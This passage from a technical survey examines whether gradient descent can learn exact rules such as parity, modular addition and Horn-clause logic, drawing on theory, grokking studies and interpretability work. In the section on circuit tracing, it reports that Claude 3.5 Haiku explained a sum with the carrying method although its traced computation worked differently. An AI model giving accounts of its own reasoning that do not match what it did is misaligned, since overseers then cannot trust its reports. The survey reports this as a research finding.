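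The 2017 bound is an average over possible targets, so it doesn't show that any particular parity is hard to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable long short-term memory network can learn the parity of all the bits. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) argues that even this fixed rule is hard for a randomly initialised network. The proof concerns learning the distribution of bit strings with even parity. It pairs each bit with an irrelevant random one and considers every way of swapping bits within the pairs. This gives 2^n versions of the task, and the proof assumes that such a network would find them all equally hard. If the original task were easy, every version would be easy, which contradicts known limits. The assumption is less plausible for a recurrent network, which applies the same weights to each bit in turn. On the original task it only has to learn when to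 flip a stored bit, but on the swapped versions it also has to learn which positions to ignore.

### Averages and individual examples

The known limits come from the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns developed in the 1990s. In this model a learner receives only averages over the data, such as how often the first bit agrees with the label, and never individual examples. Each average may contain a small error. Learning parities this way takes enormously many queries, for the same reason that the gradient contains so little signal. Each entry of a gradient is also an average over the data. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed in 2015 that a statistical query learner can simulate gradient methods that use approximate gradients, so the limits apply to those methods too.

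A learner that uses the examples one by one can easily find a parity if the labels contain no errors. Suppose the hidden rule is the parity of some of three bits. The input 001 has an odd label, so the rule must use the third bit. The input 011 has an even label, so it must use the second bit too. The input 110 has an odd label, which the second bit already explains, so the rule does not use the first. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, does the same for longer inputs. For 30 bits, a few more than 30 random examples are usually enough.

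This method fails when a small share of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that no efficient method can handle wrong labels in general, and some cryptographic schemes rely on that belief.

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, sometimes only one, rather than from an average over all the data. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the 2017 bound doesn't prove that ordinary training fails on parity, since a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples.

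Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn, including parities, if the network starts from specially constructed weights. The construction doesn't depend on the rule to be learned. They also proved that with gradients averaged over all the data and a little added noise, no starting weights allow a network of feasible size to learn random parities in a feasible number of steps.

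The negative result uses a quantity called cross-predictability. To compute it, draw two rules at random from a family, average the product of their answers over all inputs, square the result, and then average over many such draws. If the rules are parities of k out of n bits, the result is 1 divided by the number of such parities, because two of them are uncorrelated unless they are the same. Abbe and Sandon prove that the error of the trained network is at least

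½ − C × (1/m + cross-predictability)^¼,

where m is the batch size and C depends on the network, the noise and the length of training. When m is very large and the cross-predictability very small, the error has to stay close to 50%. When m is 1, the formula allows any error at all.

The positive result rules out any general theorem that gradient descent can't learn parities, so a proof of failure needs an assumption about the starting weights, the batches or the noise. It doesn't show that gradient descent can learn parities from ordinary starting weights, because it uses special weights that already contain a learning program for gradient descent to run. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that with ordinary random weights, training fails on rules of this kind even without added noise.

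Two works from 2026 show that we can conclude little about typical rules from the hardness theorems. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that if a type of network can express all parities, full-batch gradient descent cannot learn every rule the network can express within a feasible number of steps. Most rules may still be learnable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses a theorem that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn simple two-layer networks in general, even if it may return any kind of predictor. The theorem makes no assumptions about the data, so it doesn't imply that practical networks are unlearnable, but it does imply that some rules are out of reach for every efficient method, not only gradient descent.

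### Ordinary training finds small parities

The signal is much larger when a parity uses only a few bits, because there are fewer candidates. If there are N possible parities, the typical correlation is at most 1/√N of the size of g:

| The hidden parity uses | Number of candidates | Typical correlation, as a share of the size of g |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 bits | 19,600 | at most 1/140 |
| 4 of 50 bits | 230,300 | at most 1/480 |
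| 10 of 50 bits | 10 billion | at most 1/101,000 |
| any of 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 1/33,000 |
| any of 50 bits | 1.1 million billion | 1/34 million |

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that networks do learn such sparse parities through ordinary training. They tested 15 network configurations on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two, three or four relevant bits. In each case, at least a fifth of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tested. Small transformers also succeeded, but they needed batches of at least 16 examples. Networks learned the parity of 3 bits out of 50 as well.

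During most of a typical run, the loss and the error hardly moved, and then both fell quickly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the explanation this pattern suggests, that the network searches blindly until it happens on the right one of the 19,600 candidates. In a blind search, some runs would succeed almost immediately, yet none did in a million trials. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and little on the random examples that followed. Widening the network also brought diminishing returns, whereas a blind search should speed up in proportion to the number of units searching.

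They propose instead that small differences between the slopes gradually pick out the relevant bits. Suppose the input has 51 bits, each +1 or −1, and the rule is the parity, or product, of four of them. The network is a single unit with every weight equal to 1, which adds its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the loss is minus the product of the output and the right answer, the slope for a given weight is minus the average of parity × bit × vote, where the vote is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the parity by one of its own bits removes that bit, since its square is 1. So parity × bit is a parity of three bits if the bit is one of the relevant four, and a parity of five if it is not.

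A majority vote correlates more with a parity of three bits than with a parity of five. The standard formula for these correlations gives slopes of about 0.00115 for the relevant bits and 0.00007 for the others, a ratio of 16 to 1. Both are so small that the difference is visible only in an average over hundreds of thousands of examples. A single unit like this can't compute the parity, but its slopes already identify the four relevant bits. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can then learn the parity, under restrictions that include very large batches, an even number of relevant bits and a particular random start. They also measured how far individual weights had moved during training and found that this distance grew steadily while the loss curve was still flat. When they trained on a limited set of examples, some networks showed grokking.

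These results contradict the objection's third premise as stated. The premise requires partly right variants of the rule, but simpler parities don't provide them, because they all score 50%. Training instead passes through networks whose outputs correlate very slightly with the full parity. The premise also fails for a deep network that Barak and colleagues trained, which learned parity almost perfectly even though training the same network layer by layer did no better than guessing. The 2019 theorem about deep and shallow networks still holds for its own family of data, but not in general.

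Ordinary training can find a rigid rule with three relevant bits among fifty, but it soon becomes impractical as the number of relevant bits grows. With constant noise in the gradients, the number of computational steps needed to learn a parity of k bits out of n grows at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of k, for any network design. In the experiments, the growth also became steeper on longer inputs.

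### Rules that training can learn in stages

A rule with many relevant bits can still be easy to learn if parts of it are useful on their own. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) compares the parity z₁z₂z₃z₄ with a "staircase", z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, whose terms add one bit at a time. Both rules use the same four bits out of d.

A model can reduce its error on the staircase by learning one term at a time. The four terms are uncorrelated, so a model that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 4. Learning z₁ reduces the error to 3, adding z₁z₂ reduces it to 2, and each further term reduces it by another 1. For the single product, the error stays at 1 until the model uses all four bits. Once a network has learned z₁, the term z₁z₂ also makes the second bit much easier to detect, because the network has to find only one new bit.

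Abbe and colleagues define a rule's leap as the largest number of new bits that a learner must find at once, when it takes the terms in the best order. They conjecture that a rule with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps, or d steps if L is 1. For an input of 100 bits, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Rule | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
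| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

In one experiment, they trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100-bit inputs. The rule was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error dropped once for each term, with long flat stretches in between. The largest leap in this rule is 5, which corresponds to about 100 million training steps. A product of 14 bits without the earlier terms has a leap of 14, which would take about 10²⁶ steps.

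The conjecture covers rules that depend on a small, fixed number of bits, and allows for rare exceptions. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it only for certain rules on normally distributed inputs, learned by two-layer networks with a modified training procedure. If it holds more widely, whether a rule contains a rigid part matters less than whether the training data also reward the steps that lead to it. The training method can also provide those steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one relevant bit turns a parity of three bits into a parity of two. By the estimates it cites, this cuts the number of examples needed for 100-bit inputs from around 10,000 to around 100.

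### Sharp solutions in transformers

Sparse parities depend on only a few bits, so they barely test the premise that near variants fail when a rule depends on every bit of a long input. Hahn and Rofin fill this gap with their work on transformers. They measure a rule by its average sensitivity over all inputs. For inputs of 101 bits, this is 101 for full parity, about 8 for majority and 3 for a parity of three bits.

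A transformer has trouble with high sensitivity because it combines information from different positions through weighted averages. When an average covers n positions fairly evenly, flipping one bit moves it by only about 1/n, yet for parity this change has to reverse the answer. Transformers can amplify this change through layer normalisation, which divides activations by their spread. If the spread is close to zero, the division makes small differences large, but slight changes to the parameters then also change the spread by a large factor, and the amplification no longer fits the rule.

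This is why a transformer that computes full parity on very long inputs is isolated in parameter space. If the transformer is wide, even a tiny random change to its parameters produces an average squared error of about 1, which is no better than always outputting 0. Hahn and Rofin's theorem does not show this for majority or sparse parities, whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than input length.

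Gradient descent can still reach a sharp solution at moderate input lengths. In 39 successful training runs on the parity of 25 bits, Hahn and Rofin found that the loss dropped suddenly at the same moment the networks became much more sensitive to small changes in their parameters, which showed that they had reached a sharp solution. However, even the slightest deviation from an exact solution causes errors once inputs are long enough, which helps explain why transformers that learn parity on short inputs fail on longer ones. The problem largely disappears if the model writes out the running parity after each bit.

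Sharpness also affects which rule a network learns when several fit the training data. Hahn and Rofin generated random rules on 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. On average, the rules the networks extrapolated to the remaining inputs were less sensitive than the true ones. When new networks were trained on all 1,024 inputs, those that learned the extrapolated rules reached flatter solutions than those that learned the true rules. A network can therefore answer correctly on the training data while following a less sensitive rule than the intended one. This need not do harm on real data, where the true rule may itself have low sensitivity.

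### When the exact rule does not have the lowest loss

Parity is hard because the loss has almost no slope toward the rule, but a loss can also slope away from an exact rule. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, examined the language aⁿbⁿ, made up of strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that reads such a string one letter at a time and predicts the next has to count the a's.

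They built a small long short-term memory network by hand that counts exactly, and it made no errors on any string up to n = 1,500. The best of the networks they trained on strings with n up to 21 first failed at n = 73. The hand-built network was not at a minimum of the standard loss, with or without the usual penalties on large weights, so even a training run that started at the exact solution would tend to leave it.

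This happens because the training set is a finite sample. The process that generated the strings adds another a with a probability of 70%, however many have come before. But no training string had more than 21 a's, so a network that always predicts a b after the 21st has a lower training loss than the exact network. A network can also lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities to match other accidents in the sample.

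Lan and colleagues argue that more training data would not solve the problem. It should help in principle, since with unlimited data the true probabilities minimise the standard loss, but the correction would be extremely slow. A random string has a 0.7⁷³ chance, or about 5 in a trillion, of having n of at least 73, so strings that long have almost no effect on the loss.

They propose adding to the loss the network's description length, which is the number of bits needed to write its weights as fractions. In their scheme, a weight of 2/5 takes 13 bits. Fitting accidents in the sample requires very specific weights, and the extra bits for those weights add more to the loss than the better fit removes. With this objective, the exact counting network is at a minimum.

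However, gradient descent can't easily use this objective. Changing a weight from 0.4 to 0.401 turns 2/5 into 401/1000 and lengthens its encoding from 13 bits to 41, and other small changes shorten it just as abruptly. The ordinary penalties on large weights change smoothly, but they measure only a weight's size, not the length of its encoding.

An earlier project, Lan, Geyer and colleagues' *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), avoided gradients. It used an evolutionary search to find networks with short descriptions, repeatedly altering candidates and keeping the better ones. The search produced small networks for aⁿbⁿ, several harder languages and addition. Many were completely accurate and simple enough for the researchers to prove them correct for inputs of any length.

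The 2024 comparison covers one language, one small design and one particular hand-built network, so other exact solutions might behave differently. The Neural GPU's success at addition shows that gradient descent can sometimes find a rule that works far beyond its training lengths. Unlike near variants of parity, near variants of the counting rule work so well on ordinary strings that training gets almost no signal to replace them with the exact rule.

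## How small networks build exact rules from feature directions, from 2022

A training run can show that a network has learned an exact rule, but not how its weights compute it. Since about 2022, researchers have studied the internals of small networks to find out. In the cases they understand best, the network turns its inputs into feature directions and combines them with smooth operations. The result becomes exact only in the last step, when the network picks the answer with the highest score.

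The tools for finding feature directions mostly use gradient descent themselves, so their successes and failures are also evidence about the objection.

### Searching for a direction

The simplest tool is a linear probe. A researcher records a network's activations on inputs with known labels, such as French and non-French sentences. Training then gives each activation a weight so that the weighted sum predicts the label, and the list of weights is the direction. If the weights start at zero and both labels are equally common, the first step of gradient descent moves them in the direction from one label's average activations to the other's. The loss is also bowl-shaped, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a wrong answer. However, a probe may find information that the network never uses.

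A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Its loss is the squared error of the approximation plus, in the standard version, a penalty that keeps most of the directions inactive. A direction that only roughly matches a feature still picks up part of its signal, so each small turn toward the feature lowers the loss.

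This tolerance also makes the loss a poor guide to whether the dictionary is right. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, but their approximations still explained 71% of the variance. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active features for every input, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none.

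Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on activations from real language models while keeping parts of each autoencoder random. In one version, every dictionary direction had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated test of feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The search found a slope to follow, which the objection predicts it won't, but the slope led to dictionaries that scored well and missed most of the true features.

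### Matching directions to the steps of a program

A direction explains more if changing it changes the network's output in a predictable way. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method based on this idea, called distributed alignment search. The researcher writes a small program that the network might be following, whose intermediate values are called causal variables. The researcher then uses gradient descent to search for a direction, or a group of directions, that corresponds to each variable. The network's weights stay frozen (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025), and training adjusts only the map from activations to variables.

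To test a candidate direction, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the activations along that direction from one run into the other. The researcher then makes the same swap in the program. If the direction is right, the network and the program should give the same answer. The alignment's score is the share of swaps on which they agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "A and B". It rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. Suppose A is 0 and B is 1, and the researcher copies in A from a run where both are 1. The program now gives "true". If the researcher assumes that the network's first internal number represents A, the same swap gives −0.26, or "false". Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees separates A from B, and the output improves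 on the way:

| Coordinates rotated back by | 0° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output after the swap | −0.26 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

At 20 degrees, every possible swap gives the right answer. A partly correct rotation works better than none, so gradient descent has a slope to follow even though "A and B" is an exact rule.

The method also worked on a rigid rule. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of items and output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. If each pair matches half the time, independently of the other, a network that uses only one pair is right 50% of the time. The trained network learned the task perfectly. The search then found a representation of whether each pair matched, and every swap had the effect the program predicted.

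*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. This version gives each dimension a mask between 0 and 1, which relaxes the choice to include the dimension or leave it out.

These results depend on restricting the map to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They tested flexible maps on language models with random weights, using the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The maps reached a perfect score, although an untrained model can't do the task. Linear maps avoid this problem, but there is evidence that networks store some features non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those.

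Alignment search also leaves the hardest part to the researcher, who has to supply the program. The program is the part of the explanation most likely to be rigid, and gradient descent only finds where the network represents its variables.

### Addition modulo 113

The best-understood network that learned an exact rule does addition modulo 113. The inputs are two numbers from 0 to 112, and the sum wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. XOR is addition modulo 2.

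Most small changes to this rule make it wrong for all or nearly all pairs. The rule a + b + 1 is never right, and a + 2b is right only when b is 0, which is 1 case in 113 and no better than guessing. A version that wraps around at 112 is an exception, because it is right whenever the sum is below 112, which is about half of all pairs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and worked out how it computed the answers. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. For a frequency k, the number a sits at k × a/113 of a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle along two feature directions.

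With k = 14, the number 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°, ignoring full turns. These angles add up to 210.3°, the angle for 37, which is the right answer. The network multiplies the angles' cosines and sines instead of adding the angles directly, using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. In this example, that gives −0.77 × 0.34 − 0.64 × 0.94 = −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3°. A similar identity gives the sine.

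The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise. But with k = 1, the neighbouring answers score 0.9985, so the right answer leads by only 0.0015. Any other single frequency has the same problem with different wrong answers. For example, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right answer with k = 14, and 11 away with k = 41.

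The trained network added up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Because each frequency confuses different answers, the others can correct it. If all five have equal weight, the scores are:

| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total | Right answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | – |
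| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 | 6.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 | 3.60 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, those 16 away from the correct answer score highest. The correct answer therefore leads by at least 2.41 out of a maximum score of 5, about 1,600 times its smallest lead with one frequency. The trained network weights its frequencies somewhat unequally, so its exact margins differ.

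Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Networks trained from four other random starts used different frequencies, three or four each.

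This algorithm has near variants that work, although the rule mostly does not. Dropping frequency 52 entirely would still leave the right answer ahead in every case, by at least 0.76 out of 4. The algorithm also improves by degrees as it gets stronger. Suppose a network multiplies all its scores by a strength that starts at zero, and the softmax formula turns the results into probabilities. The probability of the right answer is then:

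| Strength | With one frequency | With the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 36% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 93% |

The loss falls all the way along this path because even a weak trace of the right algorithm predicts better than guessing, although a + b + 1 is useless. How close two rules are in wording doesn't determine how close they are in parameters, as was also true of "and" and "or".

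### From memorised answers to the rule

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on tasks of this kind. Nanda and colleagues' network showed the same pattern. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did poorly on unseen pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

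The jump looks like a sudden discovery, but two other measures moved earlier. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the five frequencies of the final algorithm. It shows how well the partly built algorithm works without interference from memorised answers. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those five frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Together they divide training into three phases:

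| Phase | Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, while restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Restricted loss kept falling and test loss suddenly dropped |

The network had therefore built most of the algorithm before its accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Barak and colleagues found similar hidden progress on sparse parities. In both cases, someone watching only the accuracy could conclude that training was making no progress. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures can't forecast a jump in accuracy, because computing them requires the final frequencies, which differ from run to run. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

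The training loss alone does not explain why the network replaced its memorised answers, since the loss was already close to zero and had little slope left. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. In their main experiment it removed 0.1% per step, which would reduce an unused weight to 37% of its size after 1,000 steps. Weight decay favours solutions that give the same answers with smaller weights. To memorise, the network must store many separate pairs, whereas the rotation algorithm handles all pairs with the same few waves. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and then dropped sharply during cleanup, as expected if weight decay drove the change.

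Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, led to grokking in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats modular addition as a competition between two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and hypothesises that no other family affects the loss much.

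The amount of data also affects this competition. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs learned the rule without a delay, while those trained on 10% or 20% did not learn it within 40,000 passes. With a modulus of 53, there are only 2,809 pairs, and the networks kept their memorised answers until Nanda and colleagues made the weight decay five times stronger. They suspect that memorising so few pairs takes too little weight for the usual weight decay to discourage it. Grokking therefore occurs when the training data are enough to determine the rule but few enough to memorise easily, and not every network that learns an exact rule goes through it.

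### Why training finds the frequencies

The algorithm shows that a network can represent modular addition, and the training runs show that gradient descent can learn it, but neither explains why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this point and tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training data.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain in detail how two-layer networks learn modular addition. They trained the networks mostly on all possible sums modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input and output weights followed waves of a single frequency, and the 512 neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

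Before training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the network, that one frequency comes to dominate each neuron during training. The dominant frequency is the one that starts out largest and whose input and output waves are best aligned, because it grows exponentially faster than the others.

A short calculation shows why the alignment matters. Let A, B and C be the angles of the two inputs and a possible answer. Suppose a neuron adds cos(A + φ) and cos(B + φ), where φ is the shift of its input wave, and squares the sum. The square contains the term cos(A + B + 2φ), so the output wave fits best if its shift is 2φ, and He and colleagues found this doubling in the trained neurons. Multiplying the term by the output wave cos(C + 2φ) gives ½ cos(A + B − C), which is the score that the rotation algorithm needs,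 plus ½ cos(A + B + C + 4φ), which is noise.

The useful part is the same for every neuron of a given frequency, while the noise depends on φ. If the neurons' shifts are spread evenly around the circle, the noise cancels and the useful parts add up. He and colleagues observed such a spread and compared the result to a majority vote. The squares also leave false signals for the answers 2a and 2b, each half as strong as the true signal, but with all the frequencies included, the right answer still scores highest.

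This explains why modular addition gives gradient descent a much better start than parity does. Only one candidate helps with a hidden parity, while all 56 frequencies help with addition modulo 113. Each neuron can amplify whichever frequency its random start favours, and the network can combine the results. However, the proof only covers neurons that square their input and training that starts from very small weights. The main experiments used a more common type of neuron.

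### Two exact algorithms for the same rule

Networks do not always compute modular addition in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They varied the networks' attention, the mechanism that sets how much a transformer reads from each position. With normal attention, the networks used the rotation algorithm, which the researchers call the Clock. When they fixed attention so that the networks always read equally from both numbers, the networks used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

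The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of rotating one by the other. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find a pair's sum from the line its midpoint is on. The score for an answer c is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|.

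The Pizza algorithm is weak on opposite points, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the same midpoint even though their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but some are close to it, and small errors can then change the answer.

The network makes up for this by combining several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 1.7% for guessing. With six circles, it answered all of them correctly. An incomplete version of this exact algorithm therefore performs far better than chance, contrary to what the objection assumes about such rules.

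Multiplying the Clock's score by (1 − s) + s × |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| gives a continuous family of formulas, with the Clock at s = 0 and the Pizza at s = 1. The factor is always positive because the modulus is odd, so the right answer has the highest score for every s from 0 to 1. In principle, one exact method can therefore change into another without losing accuracy along the way.

It is less clear whether the weights of a real network could follow such a path. Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention at different points between fixed and normal. Training produced Pizzas when attention was close to fixed and Clocks when it was close to normal, with a sharp transition in between. Some networks near the transition may use both algorithms, with certain circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. But they trained each network separately and did not follow a single network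 from one algorithm to the other.

Many of their networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to future work. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found some version of the rotation algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer transformers typically use only a few frequencies, while simpler networks without attention use every available frequency.

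### Arithmetic and two-step inference in a production model

Larger language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text rather than from a dedicated training set. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, then graphs which features influenced which others on a single prompt. They tested the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

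For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other computed the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

Neither path has to solve a rigid problem. The first path can be quite inaccurate, because any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95. The second path is addition modulo 10, which has only 100 cases, and a model can learn them one at a time. Together the paths give the exact answer for this sum, even though the first is approximate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which does not match the graph.

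Studies of other models disagree about how general the arithmetic inside them is. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three openly available models represent numbers on a helix, with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and found evidence that they add by a version of the Clock algorithm. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Both accounts can be partly true, since Claude's feature for last digits repeats every 10, like a wave, but covers only one entry in the addition table.

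The Anthropic researchers also traced a two-step inference. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which looks like a memorised association, so the model seems to have combined inference with a shortcut. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for tracing other models, and the tutorial for them includes a similar two-step example in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

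Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to compare the length of the current line with the maximum, and it represents both as positions along curves in activation space. Its attention rotates one curve against the other to estimate how much room is left. Here again, the model uses a smooth geometric operation to compare whole numbers.

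Circuit tracing has limits as evidence. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement features reproduce the model's computation only approximately, and the graphs do not explain how attention chooses which words to read from. The graphs describe what a trained model does on particular prompts, but they do not show how training produced that behavior or whether the model would apply the same steps to every similar question.

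### Rules without a smooth symmetry

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case because its steps are rotations. Between "add 3" and "add 4" there is a rotation that adds 3.5, so the discrete rule fits naturally into a continuous space. The network also sees a large share of the problem in training, with thousands of examples from the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs (113 values each).

Some other rules have the same structure in a less obvious form. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer can learn multiplication modulo a prime by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which is every number except 0. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, 2 × 6 is the fifth, which is 5. The learned algorithm becomes simple when the numbers are put in this order, though earlier researchers had described it as needing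 all frequencies at once.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the idea beyond numbers to networks that learn to combine other reversible operations, including permutations, which reorder a list. Such a network can represent each operation as a matrix and combine two operations by multiplying their matrices. This covers a large class of exact rules, but all of them are reversible. For example, subtracting a from a + b always recovers b.

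Unlike rotations, many logical operations can't be reversed. If A is false, "A and B" is false whatever B is, so B can't be recovered and no rotation can represent "and". Gradient descent can still learn "and" by shifting a threshold, but this doesn't push it toward a rule that, like the rotation algorithm, covers thousands of unseen cases. Symmetry alone doesn't make a rule easy to learn either. Parity can be computed by adding a half-turn for each bit that is 1, but it is still hard to learn when the relevant bits are hidden among many others.

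The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and researchers still have not fully explained some much smaller networks, such as the AlgZoo models that the Alignment Research Center published as test cases. The network that compared two pairs of items is better evidence for logic in general, because its program has to check whether things are the same as well as add them. Small transformers have also grokked two-step inference over invented facts, a task in which no rotation connects one fact to the next.

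## Language models reasoning in a single pass, from 2022

Tracing a small network's internal steps can settle whether it follows a rule or uses a shortcut. An easier test is to give the network new problems of the same kind, sampled in a different way. The rule works equally well on these problems, but a shortcut may not.

### Logic problems with a known solution

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to a set of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists some facts, such as "Alice is lonely", and some rules, such as "If lonely, then tame". The task is to decide whether another statement follows from them. Each rule has one to three conditions and a single conclusion, with no "or" and no "not". Logicians call such rules Horn clauses. The adjectives come from a fixed list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answers.

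One of the examples has 66 rules and three facts, namely that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely. The question is whether she is dull. To find out, apply every rule whose conditions are already established, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat:

- The first round shows that Alice is tame, hypocritical and homely.
- The second adds friendly, helpless, perfect and proud.
- In the third, "If friendly, then dull" applies, so the answer is yes.

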